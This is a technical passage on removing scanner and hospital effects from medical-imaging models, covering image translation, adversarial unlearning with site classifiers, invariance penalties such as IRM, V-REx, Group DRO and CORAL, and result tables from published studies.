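Generative networks can make larger changes, such as redrawing a scan from machine A as if it came from machine B. If researchers have scanned the same people on both machines, they can train a network to turn one image into the other and measure the error directly. Usually they have only scans of different patients from each machine. CycleGAN, a common method for this situation, trains one network to translate from A to B and another to translate back. Other networks score how closely the translated images resemble real ones from each machine. Training also penalises differences between an original image and the same image after translation to B and back.

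Translation can change signs of disease, because the translated images must resemble B's images as a group, and those reflect B's patients as well as its scanner. If 10% of A's patients and 90% of B's patients have the disease, a network that matched B's images perfectly would have to make healthy-looking images look diseased for at least 80% of A's patients. The return penalty doesn't reliably prevent this, because the second network can learn to undo the change.

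In their COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues deliberately used generative networks to change the apparent diagnosis in images. A team using such networks only to match two scanners could do the same by accident if disease rates differed between the two sets of images.

Developers can reduce the risk by training the translator on groups with similar ages, sex ratios and disease rates. They can then measure organs or tumours before and after translation and ask radiologists to look for findings that appeared or vanished. These checks are needed because a false tumour can look realistic.

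Phantoms provide another check. The 2025 CT benchmark with 13 scanners uses a phantom shaped like a human body, so the anatomy is identical on every machine and researchers don't have to adjust for case mix. Any difference that remains after harmonisation comes from the equipment or from the harmonisation itself. However, a single phantom can't show whether a method preserves signs of disease across patients with different bodies and stages of illness.

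## Adversarial unlearning of scanner and site

*Adversarial unlearning* changes the features that a network extracts from images, whereas harmonisation corrects the measurements or images before the network learns from them. Developers attach a second network, the site classifier, which predicts the hospital or scanner from these features. They then train the feature extractor to make the site classifier fail while keeping the features useful for the diagnosis.

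The site classifier is trained with each image's recorded site as the label. The finished network doesn't need that record, so a new hospital can run it without the calibration sample that ComBat requires. But training targets only the site effects present in the training data, and a new scanner may produce different ones.

### Gradient reversal

During training, a program calculates a gradient for each weight in the network, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. It then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. *Gradient reversal* adds a layer between the feature extractor and the site classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back from the site classifier by −λ, where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses.

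The site classifier's own weights lie beyond this layer, so they change in the usual direction and the classifier gets better at recognising sites. The feature extractor receives the reversed gradient and changes in a way that makes sites harder to recognise. For a weight *w* in the feature extractor and a learning rate *η*,

change in *w* = −*η*(∂*L*task/∂*w* − λ ∂*L*site/∂*w*).

Suppose a feature helps predict both the diagnosis and the site, so that increasing its weight changes the task loss at a rate of −0.5 and the site loss at a rate of −0.8. Subtracting λ times the site rate from the task rate gives −0.5 + 0.8λ. At λ = 0.2 this is −0.34, so training increases the weight. At λ = 1 it is +0.3, so training decreases the weight. The direction switches at λ = 0.625. With a larger λ, training therefore gives up more diagnostic information to hide the site.

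Gradient reversal trains features to maximise a site classifier's loss, which is highest when the classifier is confidently wrong, not when it is guessing. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, tried it on brain scans from two datasets, and the site classifier ended with an accuracy of 7.2%. Swapping its answers would have given 92.8% accuracy, so the scanner could still be identified from the features.

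### The confusion loss

Dinsdale and colleagues instead use a *confusion loss*, which is lowest when the site classifier gives every site the same probability. This table compares the two losses for a single scan when there are two scanners.

| Probability given to the true scanner | Site loss | Confusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
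| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.31 |

Gradient reversal pushes the features towards the bottom row, and the confusion loss pushes them towards the middle one.

Dinsdale and colleagues train the network on one small batch of images at a time. Each batch goes through three steps, and each step changes only some of the weights.

1. **Task.** The feature extractor and the task predictor learn the task, such as estimating age. The loss is *L*task = Σₙ (average error on scanner *n*), so a scanner with many images doesn't dominate.
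2. **Site.** The site classifier learns to recognise the scanner from the current features, which stay fixed. With *M* images, and *p*ᵢₖ as the probability it gives to scanner *k* for image *i*, the loss is *L*site = −(1/*M*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ,true, where "true" is the scanner that took image *i*.
3. **Confusion.** The feature extractor changes while the site classifier stays fixed. With *N* scanners, the loss is *L*conf = −(1/*M*) Σᵢ Σₖ (1/*N*) log *p*ᵢₖ.

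The total loss is *L*task + α*L*site + β*L*conf, where the developer sets the weights α and β. The site and confusion losses act against each other, so they need separate steps.

The site step has to come before the confusion step because the confusion loss affects the features only through the site classifier. If that classifier hasn't learned that one scanner's images are blurrier, the loss won't train the feature extractor to remove the blur. After every change to the features, the classifier has to be trained again to detect whatever site information remains.

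Dinsdale and colleagues first train the network on its task and the classifier on site, without unlearning, until performance on the task stops improving. If the site classifier recognises three scanners almost perfectly before unlearning and later drops to 33%, which is chance level, the drop is evidence that information has gone. A classifier that had never learned to recognise the scanners would also score 33%. Starting this way also saves time, because unlearning raises the training time per batch from 0.88 to 1.53 seconds. Unlearning does not increase the time a finished network takes to process a scan.

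### Estimating age from three scanners

Dinsdale and colleagues tested the procedure on a network that estimates age from a brain MRI scan. The training scans came from UK Biobank (5,508 scans), OASIS (813 scans, all of healthy people) and the Whitehall II study (452 scans), and each study used a different Siemens scanner. The table gives the network's average error in years on test scans and the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the site from the network's features, where guessing gives 33%.

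| Training | UK Biobank | OASIS | Whitehall II | Scanner identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Loss averaged by scanner, no unlearning | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| Loss averaged by scanner, with unlearning | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

Unlearning removed nearly all the scanner information that the classifier could find, with little effect on the accuracy of the age estimates. The mean of the three errors fell from 3.44 years to 3.36 with the new task loss alone and to 3.28 with unlearning added, so about half of the small improvement came from giving the scanners equal importance.

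The researchers also cut every dataset to 452 scans so that the scanners contributed equally. Errors rose with both kinds of training, but less with unlearning (to 4.11, 4.10 and 3.11 years) than without it (to 5.31, 5.80 and 3.50 years). The site classifier did no better or worse than before, so there was no reason to discard the extra scans.

A more useful test is whether unlearning helps on a scanner that was absent from training.

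| Training scanners | Test scanner | Ordinary | Loss averaged by scanner | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, OASIS | Whitehall II | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |
| UK Biobank, Whitehall II | OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| OASIS, Whitehall II | UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |

Dinsdale and colleagues' conclusion that the features generalise better after unlearning depends mainly on UK Biobank, because unlearning made almost no difference on Whitehall II and only a small one on OASIS. The UK Biobank result looks odd because the error and its standard deviation, 3.38 ± 2.64, are identical to those of the network trained on all three datasets, which had seen 5,508 UK Biobank scans. This may be a coincidence or a copying error in the table.

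### When the scanner predicts the age

People had similar ages across those three datasets, so a person's age was hard to guess from the scanner. To make the problem harder, Dinsdale and colleagues selected scans from UK Biobank and OASIS so that the two age ranges overlapped by only 5, 10 or 15 years. They then tested on people of all ages.

They compared ordinary training with two forms of unlearning, one that applied the site and confusion steps to every scan and one that applied them only to scans of people in the overlapping age range. In the second form, the task step still used everyone's scans. Within the overlap, the scanner predicts a person's age much less well, so the network can discard information about the scanner without losing as many signs of ageing.

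| Overlap in ages | Training | UK Biobank error | OASIS error | Scanner identified (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Ordinary | 16.5 | 15.5 | 100% |
| 5 years | Unlearning on everyone | 6.11 | 4.44 | 58% |
| 5 years | Unlearning on the overlap | 5.49 | 4.37 | 53% |
| 10 years | Ordinary | 9.66 | 13.6 | 100% |
| 10 years | Unlearning on everyone | 4.20 | 4.29 | 56% |
| 10 years | Unlearning on the overlap | 3.93 | 4.04 | 52% |
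| 15 years | Ordinary | 8.91 | 10.4 | 100% |
| 15 years | Unlearning on everyone | 3.82 | 4.39 | 57% |
| 15 years | Unlearning on the overlap | 3.75 | 3.99 | 50% |

This is the strongest evidence in the study that unlearning can weaken a shortcut, because the scanner predicted age in training but not in the test. Ordinary training led to errors of about 9 to 17 years, and unlearning reduced them to between 4 and 6. Restricting unlearning to the overlap reduced them further, but by much less. The table doesn't include a network trained with the scanner-averaged loss but without unlearning, so it's unclear how much that loss contributed.

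The same idea could work for a diagnosis. If one scanner took most of the patients' scans, developers could apply the site and confusion steps to healthy people only. This trains the features to be independent of site given the diagnosis, though only in the healthy group, whereas unlearning on everyone trains them to be independent of site overall. As with harmonisation estimated from healthy people, this works only if the scanner affects patients' scans in the same way as healthy people's.

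The site and confusion steps never use the task label, so developers could take the scans for those steps from a separate study that used the same scanners and protocols. Dinsdale and colleagues suggest this for datasets with no overlap, where unlearning would otherwise probably remove the signal the task needs.

### Outlining brain tissue

Dinsdale and colleagues also trained a network to label each point of a scan as grey matter, white matter or fluid. They scored its outlines with the Dice score, which is 0 when the network's outline and the reference outline don't overlap and 1 when they match exactly. Ordinary training on UK Biobank and OASIS gave scores of 0.906 and 0.915, and unlearning gave 0.910 and 0.916. Unlearning cut the site classifier's accuracy from 100% to 51% but barely changed the Dice scores, so the scanner information in the features had not visibly harmed the outlines.

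Unlearning helped much more when few OASIS scans had labels. The site and confusion steps could still use all the unlabelled scans, and the outlines improved greatly even with no labelled OASIS scans.

This experiment also showed that it matters where developers attach the site classifier. The network was a U-Net, which compresses the image in its early layers and expands it in its later ones. It also has connections that carry detail from the early layers to the later ones, bypassing the compressed middle.

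| Position of the site classifier | UK Biobank Dice | OASIS Dice | Scanner identified at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.910 | 0.916 | 51% |
| Compressed middle | 0.871 | 0.882 | 100% |
| Both | 0.903 | 0.912 | 55% |

When the site classifier was attached to the middle of the network, scanner information could still reach the output through the skip connections. The outlines also got worse, possibly because the compressed features had less information to spare. Attaching the site classifier close to the output is sensible because few later layers can then recover the site.

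### Limiting what the features can hold

Adversarial training against a site classifier removes only the site information that the classifier can detect. *Scanner invariant representations for diffusion MRI harmonization* (Moyer, Ver Steeg and colleagues, 2020) instead limits the total information in the features. Its network compresses a small patch *x* of a diffusion MRI scan into a code *z* of 32 numbers. A decoder then rebuilds the patch from the code and the name of the scanner, *s*.

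They want the mutual information *I*(*z*, *s*) to be small. This quantity measures how much the code reveals about the scanner, and it is zero only if the two are independent. It is hard to calculate, so the researchers minimise an upper bound. The code depends on the scanner only through the image, which means that

*I*(*z*, *s*) = *I*(*z*, *x*) − *I*(*z*, *x* | *s*).

The last term is the information that the code adds about the image once the scanner is known. It equals *H*(*x* | *s*) − *H*(*x* | *z*, *s*), where *H* stands for entropy, the uncertainty that remains. Substituting this gives

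*I*(*z*, *s*) = *I*(*z*, *x*) + *H*(*x* | *z*, *s*) − *H*(*x* | *s*).

The first term on the right is all the information the code holds about the image. The second is at most the decoder's average reconstruction loss, and the third is a constant that depends only on the data. A network whose code holds little information about the image, but still rebuilds it well, therefore has a low upper bound on the scanner information in its code.

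For example, suppose an image consists of two independent yes-or-no facts, one about the brain and one about the scanner. A code that stores both allows perfect reconstruction and holds 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 bit about the scanner. Because the decoder already receives the scanner's name, a code that stores only the brain fact also allows perfect reconstruction, and this code holds 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 bits about the scanner.

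This method also fails when no scanner imaged both patients and healthy people. If every patient came from scanner A and every healthy person from scanner B, the decoder could infer the disease from the scanner's name, so the shortest code would leave out information about the disease.

Moyer and colleagues harmonise a scan by giving the decoder the identity of another scanner, so that it reconstructs each patch as if that scanner had taken it. They trained the network without identifying which patches came from the same person. The method isn't entirely free of adversarial training, because it includes an adversarial loss that discourages unrealistic patches.

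The study used scans of 15 people on two scanners with two protocols each, and kept five people's scans for testing. The redrawn scans were closer to the real ones than those of an earlier method in all six tests. New classifiers trained on the codes could still recognise the source of a patch in some cases. Between two sources, they were right for 50%, 61% and 63% of patches, depending on the pair. Among all four sources, they were right for 41%, compared with 25% by guessing.

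When the researchers removed the term for scanner information but kept the usual penalty that compresses the code, these accuracies rose by at most five percentage points. Removing both raised the accuracy among four sources to 62%. Most of the reduction in accuracy therefore seems to have come from general compression.

Accuracy on single patches also understates how much a whole scan reveals. If a classifier were right for 61% of patches and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 101 patches would be right about 99% of the time. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Because the patches are small, the network also can't correct a scanner effect that extends across the whole head. The study measured how accurately the network redrew white matter and didn't test a diagnosis.

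### Unlearning the view of a radiograph

Developers can apply unlearning to any recorded fact about an image. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek and colleagues (2020) applied it to the view position, the direction of the X-ray beam. Bedside radiographs usually use the front-to-back view, so the view is related to how ill a patient is. In the data Janizek and colleagues used, pneumonia was twice as common in one view as in the other, according to *Advancement of Deep Learning in Pneumonia and Covid-19 Classification and Localization* (2021), a review of such classifiers.

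Their second network predicts the view from the pneumonia score alone. The features may still contain information about the view, as long as the score doesn't reveal it. This is a weaker requirement than removing the view from every feature, and it applies directly to the output that doctors would use.

Janizek and colleagues report that the resulting classifier did better than a standard one on radiographs from a hospital outside the training data. This kind of unlearning can address a shortcut that exists at every hospital and that leave-one-site-out validation would miss. But if pneumonia really is more common in one view, a score that is independent of the view can't be fully accurate, by the same argument that gives the error bound for sites.

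### Unlearning in pretrained models

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) avoids retraining the foundation model by keeping it frozen and training a small network, called an adapter, to transform its features. A hospital classifier with gradient reversal takes the adapter's output as input. Zhang reports that the hospital became much harder to predict, while disease classification stayed the same or improved, particularly on data from outside the training hospitals. An earlier version, *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification* (2025), reports a similar result on The Cancer Genome Atlas.

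An adapter takes little compute to train, and it needs hospital labels only for its own training images. But it can't recover biological detail that the frozen model never extracted, and the original features still contain the hospital's signature for anyone who uses them.

Developers can instead apply unlearning during pretraining. *AdvDINO* (Su, Harary and colleagues, 2026) builds gradient reversal into pretraining on fluorescence images of lung tumours and reports less bias from individual slides.

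Bouaziz and Chebouba did something similar with chest radiographs and measured both the site information and the effect on diagnosis. They pretrained a network on NIH and CheXpert images without using diagnoses, with the collection names as site labels. They then froze the network, trained a linear pneumonia classifier on NIH images, and tested it on images from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pneumonia challenge.

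| Pretraining | Collection identified (guessing: 50%) | Pneumonia AUC on RSNA images |
|---|---|---|
| Both collections, no unlearning | 98.9% | 0.780 ± 0.020 |
| Both collections, with gradient reversal | 85.0% | 0.724 ± 0.096 |

The figures are averages over three training runs with different random starting points, and the second number in each AUC is the standard deviation between runs. Gradient reversal left most of the site information in place. The average AUC fell, but the drop could be chance, given the large spread and only three runs. The large increase in variation between runs is the more reliable finding.

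The RSNA images are also a poor test of a new hospital. The study describes them as coming from several institutions, but the challenge took them from the NIH collection, so recognising NIH images would do little harm there. Unlearning raised the average AUC on CheXpert's validation images, which do come from another hospital. However, only 8 of those 202 images show pneumonia, so a pneumonia AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.1, and the study can't establish whether unlearning helps between hospitals.

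Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report more consistent gains. They retrained ten pathology foundation models and measured a robustness index, which is higher when images with similar features share the same biology rather than the same hospital. The index rose for all ten models, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87. In slides from five Dutch centres not used for retraining, one model's features grouped images by centre before retraining and by whether they contained tumour afterwards.

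Most scores on other tasks improved too. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. A few results got slightly worse, including one model's combined ranking on tasks with small image tiles.

Filiot and colleagues call their method label-free, but they don't describe the training recipe, so nobody else can repeat the training from the paper. The method may not use adversarial training, and it could still use scanner information in another form, such as pairs of images of the same slide from two machines. Two of the retrained models are public. Most of the researchers work for the company that developed the method.

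Filiot and colleagues' analysis gives some evidence on whether an adapter is enough. In one model, changing the scanner seemed mainly to shift the final features of all the images in the same direction, which a simple correction could undo. But retraining made images of the same tissue easier to match across scanners in much earlier layers as well as at the last layer. They infer that correcting only the final features would leave some of the scanner effect, though they didn't compare their method with an adapter such as Zhang's.

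### Losing the disease along with the site

Unlearning can remove biological information as thoroughly as scanner information. Dinsdale and colleagues deliberately trained a network to predict sex and unlearn age. Its accuracy for sex fell only from 96.3% to 95.9%, but the error of age estimates from its features rose to 17.5 years on UK Biobank and 22.9 years on OASIS, compared with 3.3 and 4.1 years for networks trained to estimate age. If age or disease differs strongly between sites, a procedure meant to remove site information could accidentally remove information about age or disease too.

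In another experiment, they trained a network to estimate age while unlearning both scanner and sex. In the training data, 80% of the younger people were women and 80% of the older people were men.

| Training | UK Biobank error | OASIS error | Scanner identified | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.45 | 4.85 | 100% | 95% |
| Unlearning sex on everyone | 5.25 | 5.62 | 100% | 65% |
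| Unlearning sex on a balanced subset | 3.53 | 4.53 | 52% | 54% |

Unlearning sex using all the subjects made the age estimates worse and didn't remove the scanner information. Training became unstable after about five passes through the data, and the loss grew rapidly. The problem disappeared when unlearning used a subset in which men and women had the same ages on each scanner. When sex was related to the scanner but not to age, unlearning on all the subjects worked about as well as on a balanced subset. The failure therefore seems to come from a link between the unlearned variable and the label, not from uneven groups as such.

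### A site classifier that is too weak

A site classifier can fail because the features contain no information about the site or because the classifier is too weak to use the information that is there. In the earlier example of two brain regions whose correlation differed between sites, a linear site classifier would do no better than guessing, so unlearning with it would leave the difference unchanged.

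Bouaziz and Chebouba suggest that their small site classifier and short training schedule were unlikely to remove every cue. They measured what remained with a linear method, so the 85% figure could understate how much remained.

Dinsdale and colleagues' figures also need some caution. After unlearning, they continued training the same site classifier until it stopped improving. A newly trained probe is a stricter test because it doesn't start from weights that unlearning has already made ineffective.

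### Many small sites

Dinsdale and colleagues also applied the method to 16 sites from ABIDE, a collection of brain scans from autism research, with between 27 and 165 training scans per site. Unlearning reduced the accuracy of identifying the site from 55.9% to 6.42%, about what random guessing among 16 sites would give. Errors in predicted age fell at every site except one, where the participants were much older than elsewhere. This exception fits the earlier finding that unlearning is riskier when site and label are correlated.

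Small sites make the site classifier harder to train. If every site supplies the same number of scans to each batch, one pass through the largest site's 165 scans uses each of the smallest site's 27 scans about six times. The classifier may then memorise individual brains instead of learning the scanner's signature. It would do well in training but poorly on new people, and the feature extractor would receive a misleading signal about what to remove. Developers can reduce the risk by slightly varying the repeated scans, for example with small rotations, or by merging small sites with similar equipment. Matching makes the shortage worse, since a site with 27 scans may have only one or two patients for a balanced subset.

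### Choosing λ, the batches and a stopping point

Values of λ, α and β rarely transfer from one study to another, because they multiply losses of different sizes. Saat and colleagues applied Dinsdale and colleagues' procedure, with its published settings, to scans from three manufacturers, and the networks either failed to converge or did poorly. Saat and colleagues then tried values from 5 to 60 for α and β, and 30 worked best for both. Dinsdale and colleagues had reported that their results hardly depended on these weights.

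After this search, unlearning worked reasonably well. Saat and colleagues compared it with three other ways of adapting a network, on two outlining tasks and six pairs of manufacturers. On the Dice score, unlearning ranked first in only one of the six pairs for each task. On a measure of how far the outline is from the true boundary, it ranked first in three pairs for one task and five for the other. Unlearning used some labelled scans from the new manufacturer, so these results don't apply to a hospital that has no labels.

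Developers can start with weights that bring the losses to a similar size, as Moyer and colleagues did, and then try several smaller and larger values. The search should include zero, which means no unlearning. Developers should repeat the promising settings with several random starting points, since Bouaziz and Chebouba chose their weight using only one and then saw large differences between runs. They should choose the weight using data from a hospital left out of both training and the final test. If several weights do equally well, the smallest risks losing the least disease information.

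Each batch should contain scans from every site. In the three-scanner study, Whitehall II supplied 452 of 6,773 training scans, so about 11% of random batches of 32 would have included none of them. Dinsdale and colleagues required at least one scan from each dataset and found that this made training more stable. Equal numbers from each site are better still for the confusion loss. If 80% of the scans in a typical batch come from one site, a site classifier with uninformative features will learn to give that site a probability of 80%, and the confusion loss will keep pushing the probabilities towards equality even though the features contain no site information to remove. When the disease rate differs between sites, the batches for the site and confusion steps should also have the same proportion of scans from people with the disease at each site.

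Developers need to watch the task and the site classifier together to decide when to stop training. Stopping makes sense once the task error on validation images has levelled off and site accuracy has stayed near guessing for several checks in a row. With two equally common sites and 200 validation images, an accuracy between 43% and 57% is consistent with guessing. Accuracy far below that range suggests that the classifier has reversed its answers, as in the gradient reversal run that ended at 7.2%. If the task loss suddenly grows, developers can return to the last stable version of the network and continue with a smaller weight or a better matched subset.

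## Invariance penalties and reweighting across hospitals

Adversarial unlearning needs a site classifier, which can be too weak or make training unstable. Developers can instead use the hospital label directly in the loss. Some methods compare the model's losses across hospitals, and others compare the features it extracts from each hospital's images. The usual baseline is pooled training, which mixes all the images and minimises the average loss.

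### One final classifier for every hospital

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) treats a network as a feature extractor, *f*, followed by a final classifier, *w*. With *R*ₛ as the average loss at hospital *s*, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the objective as

minimise Σₛ *R*ₛ(*w*, *f*), on condition that no other *w* would give a lower *R*ₛ at any hospital *s*.

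If hospital A would do better with more weight on some feature and hospital B with less, the features don't meet the condition.

Finding the best classifier for each hospital at every training step would be slow. The practical version multiplies the network's score by a number *w* fixed at 1, and penalises the slope of each hospital's loss at that point:

minimise Σₛ [*R*ₛ + λ(∂*R*ₛ/∂*w*)²].

A slope of zero means that rescaling the scores wouldn't help that hospital. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes the penalty as a measure of how far the fixed classifier is from the best one for each environment.

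Suppose hospitals A and B have the same number of patients, half of them ill. The diagnosis is coded +1 for ill and −1 for healthy, and two cues in the image are coded +1 for present and −1 for absent. The first cue, a metal marker, agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients at A and 70% at B. The second, a white patch in the lung, agrees for 80% at both. A model gives each patient a score of 0.6 times one of the cues, and its loss is the squared difference between the score and the diagnosis.

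| Cue | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average loss | Slope at A | Slope at B | Sum of squared slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.64 | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0.115 |
| White patch | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both cues have the same average loss, but only the marker has a nonzero penalty. If the marker agreed with the diagnosis for 80% of patients at both hospitals, its penalty would be zero too.

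Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features whose relation to the diagnosis varies between hospitals, so it can also penalize a real sign of disease if prevalence differs between them. Developers should therefore balance prevalence across hospitals before they apply IRM.

*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a more direct penalty, Σₛ,ₜ ‖*w*ₛ − *w*ₜ‖², on the differences between the best linear classifiers *w*ₛ for each environment. It also uses gradient reversal to make the features independent of site. These two aims conflict when disease prevalence differs between hospitals. If the features had the same distribution at every hospital, and the same features implied the same probability of disease, every hospital would have the same prevalence.

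### Comparing losses at three hospitals

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) adds the variance of the hospitals' losses to the objective:

minimise Σₛ *R*ₛ + β Var(*R*₁, …, *R*ₖ).

Another method, risk variance penalization (RVP), uses the standard deviation instead.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst hospital. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) writes this as the loss under the least favourable mixture of groups:

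minimise max Σₛ *q*ₛ*R*ₛ, where the maximum is over all weights *q*ₛ that are at least 0 and add up to 1.

A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so the maximum puts all the weight on the hospital with the highest loss.

The next table compares invented losses at three hospitals for two models and for a version of model 2 that is worse at every hospital. The variance column shows the mean loss plus ten times the variance.

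| Model | A | B | C | Mean | Mean + 10 × variance | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.567 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2, made worse | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Model 1 has the lower mean loss. Model 2 does better on the other two objectives, though on the variance objective only if β is above about 2.3. The worsened model 2 still beats model 1 on the variance objective, even though its loss is higher than model 1's at every hospital. Group DRO would favour model 1 in that case, but it can put most of its weight on a hospital whose loss is high because its labels are unreliable, which training can't fix.

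### Matching the features

Correlation alignment (CORAL) penalises differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of the features. *Moment Alignment* (2025) notes that most methods of this kind were originally for domain adaptation, where developers have unlabelled images from the new hospital. Without such images, developers can only align features across the training hospitals.

A *dependence penalty* can detect more complicated differences. One such penalty, distance correlation, compares the distance between two images' features with the distance between their hospital codes, across all pairs of images. It is high if images from the same hospital tend to have similar features, and with unlimited data it is zero only if features and hospital are independent. Mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can also be used. MMD compares the average similarity of images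 within each hospital with the average similarity between hospitals.

| Method | Penalty or objective | Which invariance demand it pursues |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | λ Σₛ (∂*R*ₛ/∂*w*)² | Stable relation to the diagnosis, in a weak form |
| V-REx | β Var(*R*ₛ) | None directly; it asks for equal losses |
| Group DRO | maxₛ *R*ₛ in place of the average | None; it limits the worst loss |
| CORAL | λ Σₛ,ₜ (‖*μ*ₛ − *μ*ₜ‖² + ‖*C*ₛ − *C*ₜ‖²) | Independence from site, for means and covariances only |
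| Dependence penalty | λ*D*(*f*, *S*) | Independence from site |

Developers can also calculate CORAL or a dependence penalty separately for patients with and without the disease. The model's features then only need to be independent of hospital among patients with the same diagnosis, so differences in prevalence alone don't lead the penalty to suppress signs of disease.

### Chest X-rays from a new country

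In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared seven such methods with pooled training. They trained networks on 249,995 images from MIMIC-CXR and 191,229 from CheXpert, and tested them on 99,934 images from PadChest in Spain. The networks predicted either eight findings or pneumonia alone.

For each method, they tried ten random combinations of settings, chose the best, and repeated the procedure five times. They chose in two ways, one based on images held back from the two training collections and the other on the NIH collection, which they used for nothing else. The table gives average AUCs on PadChest.

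| Training | Eight findings, settings chosen on training collections | Eight findings, settings chosen on NIH | Pneumonia, settings chosen on training collections | Pneumonia, settings chosen on NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| IRM | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| V-REx | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.719 | 0.712 |
| RVP | 0.847 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.725 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.860 | 0.725 | 0.730 |
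| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.756 | 0.735 |
| Pooled, on PadChest's own training images | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.841 | 0.841 |

No method consistently beat pooled training. CORAL had the largest gain in AUC, 0.038 for pneumonia, but pooled training's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.053 across the five repeats, so the gain could be due to chance. The two methods not in the table did clearly worse, with AUCs of about 0.8 on the eight findings and between 0.58 and 0.64 on pneumonia.

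The last row matters most for a hospital with its own labelled images. Training on local images gave better results than any method of transferring from other hospitals. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained this way would also learn the hospital's own shortcuts, so it might do badly elsewhere.

Results on everyday pictures are similar. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints accuracies on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Pooled training reached 85.5%, IRM 83.5%, Group DRO 84.4% and CORAL 86.2%.

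### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some recent medical results are more favourable to invariance penalties. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and V-REx clearly outperformed pooled training on an eye disease benchmark.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) tested Group DRO on CT scans from several centres, with an extra term that keeps the hospital weights from becoming too unequal. The method beat both baselines but kept failing at one centre. The researchers suspect that this centre's scanner, reconstruction or protocol was unlike any other in the training data. If so, reweighting the training hospitals can't fix the problem, because none of them produced similar images.

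Bai, Su and Nie (2026), in *CIV-DG*, penalise prediction errors that depend on the hospital among patients of similar age and the same sex. With *Y* as the diagnosis, *p* as the prediction and *D* as the age and sex group, the condition is

E[*Y* − *p* | *S*, *D*] = E[*Y* − *p* | *D*].

The penalty rises if the model overestimates risk for older women at one hospital and underestimates it at another. The researchers left out each of three chest X-ray collections in turn and reported an average AUC of 0.842, compared with 0.801 for pooled training.

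The hospital labels probably don't explain the whole gain, because a control with randomised hospital labels reached 0.825, achieving more than half of the improvement. Bai and colleagues also assume that, within an age and sex group, the hospital is unrelated to unrecorded causes of the diagnosis, such as severity. This assumption is hard to accept for MIMIC-CXR, which has an unusually large share of intensive care patients. They didn't compare their method with IRM, Group DRO or CORAL.

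### Dependence penalties against a strong shortcut

In February 2026, Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, published a benchmark of dependence penalties, adversarial training and rebalancing. They used three datasets, each with a diagnosis or other main label and a confounder:

- handwritten digits, low or high, written with thin or thick strokes
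- CheXpert radiographs, with or without pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), from women or men
- retinal scans made by optical coherence tomography (OCT), with or without deposits called drusen, and with or without an artificial filter that imitates a difference in image acquisition

None of the confounders is a hospital, but the filter is a reasonable stand-in for a scanner signature.

The researchers selected training images so that the label and the confounder matched in 95% of cases. In the hardest test, the label and confounder matched in 5% of cases, so a classifier that relied on the confounder would usually be wrong.

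Each network produced four numbers per image, two to predict the main label and two to predict the confounder. The penalties discouraged dependence between the two pairs. Rebalancing repeated images with rare combinations of main label and confounder until all four combinations were equally common, which means using each rare image about 19 times as often as a common one.

This table gives AUCs for the main label in the hardest test, how accurately a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the two numbers meant for pleural effusion (guessing would give 50%), and training times.

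| Training | Pleural effusion AUC | Drusen AUC | Sex recovered | Minutes, CheXpert | Minutes, OCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 | 6 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 | 11 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 | 11 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 | 10 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 | 76 |
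| MMD | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 | 9 |
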